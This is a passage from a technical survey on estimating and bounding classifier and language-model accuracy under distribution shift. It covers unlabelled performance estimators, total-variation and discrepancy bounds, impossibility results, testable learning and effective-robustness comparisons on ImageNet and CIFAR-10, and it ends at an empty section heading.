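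*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten estimators on 29 shifted data sets with 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each estimator ranks the models on each data set, because developers need a correct ranking to choose between models. The score is Spearman's rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. The "agreement" method here uses the whole collection of models, and relates how often they agree with each other on new data to how often they agree on old data.

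| Evaluation data | ATC | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted pictures | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet, recreated test set | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.80 |
| Wildlife cameras at new sites | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.42 | −0.12 |
| Hair colour, blond men only | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.92 |
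| Chest X-rays, ill women only | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | −0.79 |

Most earlier papers relied on corrupted pictures, which are among the easiest cases. On the chest X-rays, three of these four methods would tend to select the worst models. Optimal transport does well on the tissue slides, where agreement fails badly, and does badly on the recreated ImageNet test set, where agreement is almost perfect. Without labels, a developer can't tell which of the two methods to trust.

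The worst results come from three data sets whose evaluation data consist of one group, such as blond men, that contradicts a shortcut in the training data. Yu and colleagues think the cause is overconfidence, since models that have learned the shortcut confidently classify these men as not blond. To check whether small groups are a problem in themselves, they separately evaluated each class of another image collection that has no such shortcut. The estimators worked about as well as usual, with average correlations from 0.64 to 0.79.

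All these methods depend on the model under evaluation or on others trained on the same data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds an outside model, CLIP, which was trained on a very broad collection of captioned pictures. The method adjusts CLIP's confidence to the scale of the original model's, mixes the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one, and uses the mixture in place of the missing labels. The average error of the estimates was 6.53 points, against 6.72 for the best rival, a variant of optimal transport. That difference is only 0.19 points, though the paper calls its improvements substantial. With SigLIP as the outside model, the average error was 7.32. Using an outside model is still sensible where it was trained on inputs like the new ones.

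### Language models

A language model gives a probability for each token, so an estimator has to combine the probabilities for a whole answer into one score. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, tested 17 such scores with ATC on nine open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten science and mathematics benchmarks. They set the threshold on one to four labelled benchmarks and estimated accuracy on the others. The best score, the highest entropy at any token in the answer, gave a median error of 8 percentage points. The length-normalised probability of the answer, which seems an equally natural choice, gave a median error of 20 points.

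The results of a small classifier trained on several scores at once depended mainly on the labelled benchmarks. With one benchmark, the median error for the nine models was between 20 and 27 points, and with four it fell to between 6 and 16. The best sets of benchmarks were of medium or mixed difficulty, probably because the classifier needs examples of both right and wrong answers.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro then studied open-ended chat, which has no answer key, and measured quality by another language model's marks. They trained the estimator on ten categories of conversation and predicted the average mark in the eleventh. The predictions followed the marks closely for four of the nine models, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was clearly different from zero. Total entropy over the answer, one of the strongest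 scores on the science benchmarks, was nearly useless for chat. Success on questions with checkable answers therefore doesn't justify using the same estimator on chat, and they don't explain which models it will work for.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found a similar instability in models that reason at length before answering. Its main method, calibrated on some languages and tested on others, reduced the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 0.14 to 0.08. A variant based on token probabilities was well calibrated on data similar to its calibration data, but when calibrated and tested on different mathematics data sets, it did worse than the raw token probabilities.

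### What unlabelled inputs cannot show

The previous section showed that the same new inputs can come with different labels, so no estimate from those inputs and the old data can be right in every case. The model's confidence and its disagreements with other models also depend only on the inputs, so none of the estimators above can distinguish a harmless shift from a harmful one. If a diagnostic model's error on the same new scans could be either 6% or 30%, an upper bound must be at least 30% to cover both cases, which is at least 24 points too high if the shift is harmless.

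Garg and colleagues state that, if the classifier can be any function, its accuracy under Q can be determined from the labelled distribution P and the inputs of Q only when these and the assumptions about the shift together determine the label probabilities for every new input. If two classifiers differ on a single input, the difference between their accuracies shows which of their two labels is more probable there. A method that gave the right accuracy for every classifier would therefore also identify the best possible classifier.

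*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that existing corrections account only for changes that a language model can detect in the text. If the right answer also depends on something the text doesn't mention, such as who is asking, a change in that variable biases the estimate. The paper derives a bound on performance that allows for such variables and needs no labels from Q.

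A small labelled sample from Q removes the need for these assumptions. With 400 randomly chosen examples, the error estimate has a margin of ±6.8 points at 95% confidence. ATC's average error in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests was similar, at 6.7 points, but its error on a single shift could be far larger.

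## Bounding error on new data by a distance between distributions

An upper bound on the target error protects against estimates that are far too low, provided its conditions hold. Such bounds usually add a distance between P and Q to the error under P, since a model's error can't change much if the two distributions hardly differ. A distance that covers every possible model is usually too large to be useful, but a smaller one leaves a remainder that nobody can measure without labels from Q.

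### Total variation

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A\big|Q(A)-P(A)\big|=\tfrac12\sum_{x,y}\big|q(x,y)-p(x,y)\big|$$

In the two-group example from the first section, the event with the largest difference is "the input comes from group B". Its probability is 5% under P and 50% under Q, so the distance is 45 percentage points. For any loss between 0 and 1,

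$$R(h,Q)-R(h,P)=\sum_{x,y}\big(q(x,y)-p(x,y)\big)\,\ell(h(x),y)\le\sum_{q>p}\big(q(x,y)-p(x,y)\big)=\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The inequality drops the terms that lower the error and sets the loss to 1 in the others. The classifier's error under P is 5.8%, so its target error is at most 5.8% + 45% = 50.8%, though the true value is 22%.

The bound is loose because it has to hold for every classifier, including one that is always right on group A and always wrong on group B. That classifier's error would rise from 5% to 50%, the largest increase the bound allows. The actual classifier's error rates on the two groups differ by only 36 points, so its error rises by 0.45 × 36, or 16.2 points.

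Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version for a model ĥ that a learner has trained on n examples from P:

$$R(\hat h,Q)\le\min_{h\in H}R(h,Q)+2C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H)}{n}}+2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big|f_P(x)-f_Q(x)\big|+2\,\mathrm{TV}(P_X,Q_X)$$

P_X and Q_X are the distributions of the inputs alone, f_P(x) and f_Q(x) are the probabilities of a positive label for input x under P and Q, VC(H) is the VC dimension of the class, and C is a constant. The factors of 2 appear because the proof applies the total-variation argument twice, once to the trained model and once to the best model in the class. Suppose the class contains only the two classifiers compared in the section on diagnosing a mismatch. The second has the lower error under Q, 11%, so even with unlimited data and the same label probabilities under both distributions, the bound is 11% + 90% = 101%, which is uninformative because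 no error rate can exceed 100%.

Total variation is also hard to estimate. The best possible classifier for telling equal numbers of old and new inputs apart has an accuracy of ½ + TV(P_X, Q_X)/2, which was 72.5% for the two groups earlier. A weaker classifier underestimates the distance, so the result is no longer a bound. With inputs as varied as photographs, no finite sample can rule out a better classifier. Total variation also counts irrelevant differences in full, so the scanner logo from the earlier sections puts the distance at 100 points.

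### Discrepancy and joint error

In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues published a bound for two-class problems that counts only the differences that matter to a chosen hypothesis class H. They measure how often two classifiers from the class disagree, and how much that rate can change between P and Q:

$$\mathrm{disc}_H(P,Q)=\sup_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr\nolimits_Q\big(h(x)\ne h'(x)\big)-\Pr\nolimits_P\big(h(x)\ne h'(x)\big)\Big|$$

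Many papers use twice this quantity and call it the HΔH-divergence. If no classifier in H uses the corner where the logo appears, the logo adds nothing to the discrepancy. The full bound, for any h in H, is

$$R(h,Q)\le R(h,P)+\mathrm{disc}_H(P,Q)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in H}\big[R(h',P)+R(h',Q)\big]$$

The first term is the generalisation error. The last term, λ, is the joint error, the lowest total error that any single classifier in the class achieves on the two distributions. To prove the bound, let h\* be that classifier. If h is wrong on an input, then either h\* is wrong there or h disagrees with h\*. So

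$$R(h,Q)\le R(h^*,Q)+\Pr\nolimits_Q(h\ne h^*)\le R(h^*,Q)+\Pr\nolimits_P(h\ne h^*)+\mathrm{disc}_H(P,Q)$$

h and h\* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so Pr_P(h ≠ h\*) is at most R(h, P) + R(h\*, P). Substituting this gives the bound.

Suppose the two classifiers in the earlier class disagree on 5% of group A and 45% of group B. They then disagree on 7% of inputs from P and 25% from Q, so the discrepancy is 18 points. The second classifier has the lower total error, 7.4% + 11%, so λ is 18.4 points. The bound for the first classifier is 5.8% + 18% + 18.4%, or 42.2%, which is somewhat better than 50.8% but still almost twice the true error.

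A larger class can only increase the discrepancy and reduce the joint error. If H contains every possible rule, the discrepancy equals the total variation distance between the input distributions. If the input also determines the label in the same way under P and Q, the joint error λ is zero and the bound is again 50.8%.

Developers can estimate the discrepancy without labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The classifier must be built from two members of H, marking an input as "new" where they disagree and "old" where they agree, or the other way round. If the best such classifier has error e on equal numbers of old and new inputs, the discrepancy is 1 − 2e. In the example, it is right on 25% of the new inputs and 93% of the old ones, so e is 41% and the discrepancy is 18 points, as expected. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension of the class.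 But Stavropoulos (2026) points out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that finding the best classifier of this kind can take an infeasible amount of computation even for simple classes. Most people therefore train an ordinary linear classifier on the network's features and accept that the resulting estimate may be too low.

The joint error λ is harder to estimate, because R(h′, Q) depends on the labels of new inputs. Anyone with enough labels from Q to estimate λ could use them to test the model directly. The disagreement-discrepancy bound from the previous section avoids λ but needs an assumption about the true labels.

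Training a model to reduce only the terms we can measure is risky, since λ may grow unnoticed. Stavropoulos notes that this can happen when a learner reweights the training data to bring the two input distributions closer. It can also happen in domain-adversarial training, which changes the features instead.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál proved in 2010 that some assumption about the labels is unavoidable. They considered learners that receive labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and three assumptions that might let them succeed: covariate shift, a small discrepancy and a small joint error. No learner is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions.

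A small discrepancy doesn't suffice. Suppose there are 1,000 points in a row, and P produces the odd-numbered points while Q produces the even-numbered ones. The hypothesis class consists of thresholds, which label every point from some position onwards as positive. Two thresholds disagree on a stretch of consecutive points, where the numbers of odd and even points differ by at most one, so the discrepancy is at most 1/500, or 0.2 percentage points. The covariate shift assumption holds trivially, because no point occurs under both distributions.

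Now suppose every odd point is negative. A learner that always answers "negative" has a target error of zero if the even points are also all negative, and 100% if they are all positive. The learner receives the same data in both cases. Any fixed prediction has error rates in the two cases that add up to 100%, so every learner has an expected error of at least 50% in one of them. The cases differ in their joint error, which is 0 in the first and about 1 in the second.

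A small joint error isn't enough either. Suppose Q consists entirely of a group C that never occurs under P, and the class contains two rules that are perfect on P but give opposite answers on C. One of them is also perfect on Q, so λ is zero. But the learner can't tell which one, and the discrepancy between P and Q is 100 points.

The same paper showed that reweighting the old examples to match the new inputs can greatly increase the prediction error. All these results concern worst cases, so adaptation may still work well on many real shifts, but covariate shift and similar-looking inputs alone don't guarantee that it will.

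### Tests on trained models

A loose bound could still be useful if models or data sets with a larger bound also had a larger error. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested this on about 12,000 image classifiers in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021). They used three data sets, each divided into environments: handwritten digits at different rotations (RotatedMNIST), photographs from several collections (VLCS), and objects in different styles, such as photographs and sketches (PACS). They trained networks on some environments and tested them on another, using 100 random settings of batch size, learning rate and similar choices for each combination of environments. They used half of the new pictures to compute the distances and the other half to measure the error.

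The bounds were loose, mainly because the distances were large. The joint error was small, so one classifier on a network's features could do well on both old and new pictures, even though another could easily separate old pictures from new ones. This can happen, for example, when the old points lie on the left of a plane and the new ones on the right, with positive examples at the top and negative ones at the bottom. A vertical line separates old from new perfectly, so the distance is as large as possible, but a single horizontal line classifies every point correctly.

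The table gives the rank correlation between the bound and the target error. The H-divergence is an earlier, simpler version of the distance that uses a single classifier from H instead of the disagreement between two.

| Distance added to the error under P | Without the joint error | With the joint error |
|---|---|---|
| HΔH-divergence, training environments pooled | 0.152 | 0.509 |
| HΔH-divergence, training environments separate | 0.136 | 0.496 |
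| H-divergence | 0.027 | 0.215 |

A developer without labels from Q can compute only the middle column. The error on held-out examples from P, with no distance added, has a correlation of 0.712, higher than every value in the table. So the complete bound ranked the models less accurately than its first term alone. A tighter bound didn't guarantee a better ranking either. One version was quite tight on the rotated digits but had a correlation of 0.42 there, compared with 0.57 on VLCS.

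The distances may still contain some information. When Vedantam and colleagues fitted the weights of the two terms separately for each environment, the error under P and the HΔH-divergence together reached a correlation of 0.772. But fitting those weights requires labelled results from the new environment, and with one set of weights for all environments, the correlation was only 0.336. The most promising label-free measure was the entropy of the model's predictions on new pictures, which had a correlation of 0.734, though no such theory supports it. Most of its advantage came from the rotated digits, and on the other two data sets the error under P was the better predictor.

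Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) reached a far more favourable conclusion in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model takes an existing image network and adds a layer that turns its features into scores for concepts people understand, such as "red" or "striped". The model then classifies the image using only these scores. Developers often train the concept layer on a separate set of labelled images, so its scores may be wrong on the images the model has to classify.

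The main test used four data sets of synthetic pictures showing coloured, textured shapes. One had pictures with a single object, two had different kinds of picture with several objects, and one had abstract patterns. For every pair of data sets, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained the concept layer on one and tested it on the other, using the same frozen network. They also trained a classifier to tell the two data sets apart and computed the HΔH-divergence from its error. The correlation between this distance and the concept layer's error was above 0.9. They assumed that the joint error was negligible because each concept means the same thing in all four data sets.

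Vedantam and colleagues compared many models on one shift at a time and averaged the correlations, which is relevant to a developer choosing between models. The concept study instead kept the network fixed and changed the data sets, so it is relevant to someone choosing a training set. A distance could plausibly distinguish a mild shift from a severe one without predicting which of two networks will perform better under the same shift.

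The design of the concept study also made a high correlation easier to obtain. Four data sets give 16 pairs, and four pairs compare a data set with itself, where both the distance and the error are close to zero. Including these four pairs would raise the correlation. More importantly, the procedure in the paper's appendix takes each concept's positive examples from the first data set and its negative examples from the second. A concept layer trained this way can succeed by learning to tell the data sets apart, and will then classify nearly everything in the second as negative. Its error would be highest where the data sets are easiest to separate, so part of the correlation may result from this procedure.

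The paper's separate results on the single-object pictures fit this pattern less well. Concept layers trained on pictures in which several objects all share the concept were right 70% of the time, compared with 77% for those trained on abstract patterns, the least similar set. A distance like this seems reasonable for a first ranking of candidate training sets, but a value of 0.9 from one synthetic collection doesn't justify using the distance to estimate an error rate.

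The discrepancy and the joint error stay the same if P and Q swap places, so they don't reflect the fact that training on varied pictures and testing on a narrow set is often easier than the reverse. Transfer exponents, which a later section covers, do depend on the direction.

### A bound from optimal transport

A bound can replace the joint error with a direct measure of how much the labels have changed. Earlier bounds of this kind used the average difference between f_P(x) and f_Q(x), which has no definite value if some inputs occur under only one distribution. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) solves this by comparing the labels of each old input with those of nearby new inputs.

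They find the pairs by optimal transport. Imagine the old inputs as piles of sand that have to be moved to the positions of the new inputs. A transport plan γ states how much sand goes from each old position x to each new position x′, and the best plan has the lowest average distance. Chen and Xia add a small penalty, with weight β, that spreads the sand more evenly and makes the best plan unique:

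$$S_{\text{cov}}=\min_\gamma\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\mathrm{dist}(x,x')\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma\,\|\,P_X\otimes Q_X)\Big\},\qquad S_{\text{con}}=\mathbb{E}_{\gamma^*}\Big[W_1\big(P(y\mid x),\,Q(y\mid x')\big)\Big]$$

The product P_X ⊗ Q_X is the plan that pairs inputs at random, and γ\* is the best plan. W₁ is the transport cost without the penalty, here for moving one distribution of labels to the other. The bound is

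$$R(h,Q)\le R(h,P)+L_h\,L_{\text{pred}}\,S_{\text{cov}}+L_{\text{label}}\,S_{\text{con}}$$

L_h, L_pred and L_label are Lipschitz constants. L_h limits how much the model's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. L_pred and L_label limit how much the loss can change per unit of change in the prediction and the label, respectively, and both are 1 for absolute error. The bound covers regression and multiclass classification, and allows for labels that the input doesn't fully determine.

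Suppose house prices rise by 2,000 euros per square metre, but a model has learned 3,000, and its average error on old houses is 15,000 euros. The new houses are like the old ones but 10 square metres larger. If β is negligible, the input term is 3,000 × 10 = 30,000 euros. Paired houses differ in price by 20,000 euros, so the bound is 15,000 + 30,000 + 20,000 = 65,000 euros. The true error is at most 25,000 euros, because each extra square metre adds at most 1,000 euros of error.

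In this example the relation between area and price hasn't changed, so the shift is pure covariate shift, yet the "concept" term is 20,000 euros. That term compares the labels of different inputs, so it also includes ordinary price differences between smaller and larger houses. A large S_con therefore doesn't prove concept shift in the sense used so far.

The bound has the advantage that both shift terms can be estimated from samples. The direct method computes the best plan between the old and new samples, but it overestimates the distance when inputs have many features, because even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart. With n examples and d features, the excess shrinks only as n^(−1/d), so halving it with 20 features takes about a million times as many examples. Chen and Xia reduce the overestimate by splitting each sample in two, measuring the distance between halves of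 the same sample, and subtracting it (in squared form) from the distance between the old and new samples.

One test of the method was predicting enzyme stability, with 60 enzyme families used for training and the other 120 as separate targets. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the measured errors, and the label term was large. On handwritten digits with changing colours, the bound followed the error closely during training. On PACS, it was much looser but moved in the same direction as the error.

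The method still requires labelled examples from Q, so its results can't be compared fairly with those of Vedantam and colleagues for distances without the joint error, which use no new labels. It also requires a Lipschitz constant for the model. This is hard to obtain for large networks, so in the picture experiments the bound applies only to the last layer, with the network's features as inputs. The guarantees for the estimates hold above a sample size that the theorems don't specify.

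Label noise also causes error in the estimate of S_con. If every label is a fair coin toss, coded 0 or 1, under both P and Q, then S_con should be zero because the labelling hasn't changed. But the estimate compares individual labels, which differ half the time, so it is 0.5. Chen and Xia prove that this bias is never negative and is bounded by the amount of label noise in the two distributions. The transport bound is therefore more useful for roughly identifying where the loss comes from than for estimating the error.

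### Testable learning with distribution shift

All the bounds so far return a number even when the shift is too large for it to be useful. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proposed in 2024 that a learner should be free to refuse. In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It either accepts and returns a model h, or rejects and returns nothing. Let F be a class of rules for a two-class problem, and let opt be the lowest error under P of any rule in F. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must meet two conditions:

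- **Soundness:** if it accepts, then R(h, Q) ≤ λ + opt + ε.
- **Completeness:** if P_X = Q_X, it accepts.

A learner can easily be sound alone by always rejecting, or complete alone by always accepting. It may accept or reject a shift that does not harm its model. Both conditions must hold for every Q, but only when the training inputs come from a particular distribution fixed in advance, such as a Gaussian (the bell curve in many dimensions).

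Acceptance does not prove that the target error is low, because the soundness condition still includes λ. If the inputs stay the same but every label flips, the learner must accept, and the guarantee still holds only because λ is now close to 1.

The known efficient learners first train h on the labelled data. They then multiply h(x) by each product of input features up to some degree, such as x₁, x₁x₂ or x₁²x₃, and average each result over the old inputs and over the new ones. They reject if any of these averages differs too much between the two sets. The method works for classes in which every rule lies between two polynomials of that degree whose values are close on average under P. If the averages match, h disagrees with every rule in F about as often on new inputs as on old ones, so the discrepancy for this h is small.

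### Shift multiaccuracy

The soundness condition has a weakness when nothing has changed. If P = Q, then λ is twice opt, so the guarantee becomes 3·opt + ε. For a class whose best rule errs on 5% of cases, it allows an error of 15% plus ε, whereas ordinary learning theory promises 5% plus ε. Stavropoulos removes one of the three copies by training for a different quantity, the shift multiaccuracy error:

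$$\mathrm{SMAE}(F,h)=\sup_{f\in F}\Big(\Pr\nolimits_Q\big(h(x)\ne f(x)\big)-\Pr\nolimits_P\big(y\ne f(x)\big)\Big)$$

It is small if, for every rule f in the class, the model disagrees with f on new inputs hardly more often than the old labels do. The definition involves no labels from Q. When the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, it reduces to the multiaccuracy error, MAE(F, h), a quantity from research on fairness. Two inequalities connect it to the classical bound:

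$$\mathrm{SMAE}(F,h)\le\mathrm{MAE}(F,h)+\mathrm{disc}_{h,F}(P_X,Q_X),\qquad R(h,Q)\le\mathrm{SMAE}(F,h)+\lambda$$

Here disc_{h,F} is the largest rise, from P to Q, in the disagreement between h and any f in F. To prove the second inequality, let f\* be the rule with the lowest total error on P and Q. The target error of h is at most R(f\*, Q) + Pr_Q(h ≠ f\*), and by definition Pr_Q(h ≠ f\*) is at most R(f\*, P) + SMAE. The inequality follows because R(f\*, P) + R(f\*, Q) = λ.

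A known algorithm can reduce MAE to any small ε by calling an ordinary learner for the class repeatedly. Together, the inequalities then give

$$R(h,Q)\le\lambda+\mathrm{disc}_{h,F}(P_X,Q_X)+\varepsilon$$

The classical bound for a model with the lowest error under P has an extra term, opt, on the right-hand side, and this term disappears.

A predictor with a better guarantee can have a higher error. Suppose F contains one rule and its opposite, and 10% of the labels contradict the rule at random, so opt is 10%. If the new data has the same distribution as the training data, the joint error λ is 20%. A learner that returns the rule has a guarantee of 30% and an error of 10%. A predictor that follows the rule 90% of the time, at random, disagrees with it exactly as often as the labels do, so its SMAE is zero and its guarantee is 20%, but its error is 18%. If all the new labels contradict the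 rule, the random predictor has the lower error, at 90% instead of 100%, but λ is then 90% and neither guarantee is of much use.

The main gain is theoretical. Stavropoulos replaces the old soundness condition with SMAE(F, h) ≤ ε and keeps completeness as it was. If a class contains the opposite of each of its rules, a learner that meets the new conditions can be efficiently turned into an ordinary learner for noisy labels. The new problem is therefore at least as hard as ordinary learning, and known limits on computing time also apply to it.

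Those limits are severe even for halfspaces, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary. With d Gaussian features, the best known method takes time of about d^(1/ε²), up to constants and logarithms in the exponent. Stavropoulos proves that statistical query algorithms need at least d^(Ω(1/ε)), where Ω hides a constant factor. These algorithms learn from approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples, as many common methods do. If the hidden constants were 1, then with 100 features and an ε of 10 points, these algorithms would need at least 10²⁰ steps, and the best known method would take about 10²⁰⁰. The times are so long because the number of feature combinations to average grows quickly with their degree. With 100 features, there are about 5,000 combinations up to degree 2, but 47 trillion up to degree 10.

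The learner also needs enough examples, and the number depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class F, up to polynomial factors. To detect a shift, the learner can check whether any rule in F has a different average on old and new inputs. Even if the two distributions match, some rule will show a difference by chance, because the tags "old" and "new" are then effectively random. Rademacher complexity measures how large that difference tends to be, so the learner needs enough examples to make it small. This can take far more examples than ordinary learning requires under the same input distribution.

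## Comparing models on labelled data from a new distribution

Once developers have labelled examples from Q, they can measure each model's target error instead of inferring it from unlabelled inputs. Papers that compare models mostly report accuracy, which is 1 minus the error rate. Some rank models by accuracy under Q, and others by how far accuracy drops from P to Q. A third approach is to rank them by effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy under Q exceeds the level predicted from its accuracy under P, based on a reference set of models. These rankings can disagree, so calling one model "more robust" than another is unclear without naming the measure.

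### Why a small drop can mislead

Comparing models by their drop in accuracy favours those that were less accurate to begin with. In the two-group example from the first section, a classifier that errs on 30% of each group has no drop. The classifier that errs on 7% of group A and 15% of group B has a drop of 3.6 points, but its target error is 11%, compared with 30% for the first classifier.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give a less extreme example. Model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under Q, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. They call A more robust because it loses only 5 points, while B loses 14. But B is still slightly more accurate under Q, so a developer who needs accuracy under Q has no reason to prefer A.

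The uncertainty in B's one-point lead depends on how many examples only one of the models gets right. Suppose that out of 1,000 examples from Q, only B is right on 35 and only A is right on 25. The lead has a margin of error of about ±1.5 points at 95% confidence, so the models may well be equally good. Testing each model on a separate set of 1,000 examples would give a margin of ±3.8 points.

The drop in accuracy from P to Q is still useful to a buyer who knows only a developer's published accuracy under P, because subtracting the drop from that figure gives the accuracy under Q.

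### The repeated CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, which contains photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took pictures from the same larger collection, matched the keywords within each class, and had two of the researchers label them. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check them using the original instructions.

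Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows a few of them.

| Data | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 → 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 → 31 |
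| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

Sampling error can't explain drops this large, since the margin with 10,000 pictures is at most about one point. Years of reusing the old test sets are also an unlikely cause, because the newest models had the most opportunity to adapt to those sets but generally lost less accuracy than older ones. Recht and colleagues therefore conclude that the new pictures are slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their candidate pool, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly, so how people select test pictures can change accuracy by more than ten points.

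Models that did better on the original pictures mostly did better on the new ones too. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, summarise Mania and Sra's explanation, which has two conditions. Each example must be about as probable under Q as under P, and a weaker model must rarely be right where a stronger one is wrong. If the second condition holds without exception, so that the stronger model is right on every picture the weaker one gets right, no change in the mix of pictures can reverse their order.

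Recht and colleagues also found that each additional point of accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to roughly 1.7 additional points on the new one, and inferred that better models are more robust. Relative increases in error suggest the opposite. The best network's error nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's error less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. Which model lost less therefore depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a relative increase in error, and a fair comparison needs a baseline for how much a model of a given accuracy usually loses.

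### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues obtain this baseline from other models:

1. Choose reference models trained in the ordinary way on data from P, and measure their accuracy under P and under Q.
2. Convert each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the logit under Q from the logit under P.
4. Use the line to predict a new model's accuracy under Q, and subtract this prediction from its actual accuracy.

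If β(a) is the accuracy under Q that the line predicts for a model with accuracy a under P, then

$$\text{effective robustness}(h)=\mathrm{acc}_Q(h)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_P(h)\big)$$

A rough version for ImageNet is easy to compute by hand. The line through AlexNet and PNASNet in the table above is

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(a)=0.908\,\mathrm{logit}(a)-0.479$$

A proper fit uses many more models, but this line predicts 66.5% for ResNet-152, close to the actual 67.0%. Suppose model A's accuracies came from these two ImageNet tests. Its 80% on the original test has a logit of 1.386, so the line predicts a logit of 0.780 on the new test, or 68.6%. Its actual accuracy there is 75%, which gives an effective robustness of 6.4 points. The table adds model B and a PNASNet deliberately damaged so that it answers at random on 30% of the pictures.

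| Model | Accuracy under P | Target error | Drop | Predicted accuracy under Q | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 25% | 5 | 68.6% | +6.4 |
| B | 90% | 24% | 14 | 82.0% | −6.0 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 27.8% | 10.7 | 72.2% | 0 |
| PNASNet, 30% random answers | 58.1% | 49.4% | 7.5 | 45.4% | +5.2 |

B's figure is the least certain because we have to extend the line beyond the best reference model. Effective robustness can also mislead. In the last row, the random answers almost double the target error, yet they reduce the drop and put the model 5.2 points above the line.

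Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in a model's accuracy under Q when a technique is applied to it. For the random answers it is −21.6 points. They require a useful technique to improve both measures, and some real techniques don't. Adversarial training, which trains networks on pictures altered to fool them, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points in a test on neighbouring video frames. But it reduced accuracy under Q by an average of 8.5 points for ResNet-50, a common architecture.

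The full study covered 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, with the line fitted to 78 standard models. On the repeated ImageNet test, the line explained almost all the variation between these models. Most techniques designed to improve robustness did not improve it on natural shifts, even when they helped with artificial changes such as added noise. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always help. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, but one trained on 300 million pictures was 0.23 points below the line.

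### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested how widely such lines occur by training more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to modern networks. Instead of the logit, they used the similar probit, which converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area under the curve to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. The table gives R², the share of the variation between models that a straight line explains on this scale.

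| Training data | Evaluation data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Repeated test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Repeated test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
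| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

When Miller and colleagues varied the model's settings, training length or number of training examples, the models moved only along the line. The distance bounds in the previous section can't explain this pattern, because they only limit how far accuracy under Q can be from accuracy under P. Here the two differ substantially, yet one still predicts the other. A value of 0.536 is too low to count as a precise trend, although Miller and colleagues list all these results as precise trends.

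The clearest exception is Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides in which models have to detect tumours. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. Some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 also break the pattern. With Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel by an independent random amount, R² was only 0.44.

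### A Gaussian model of the line

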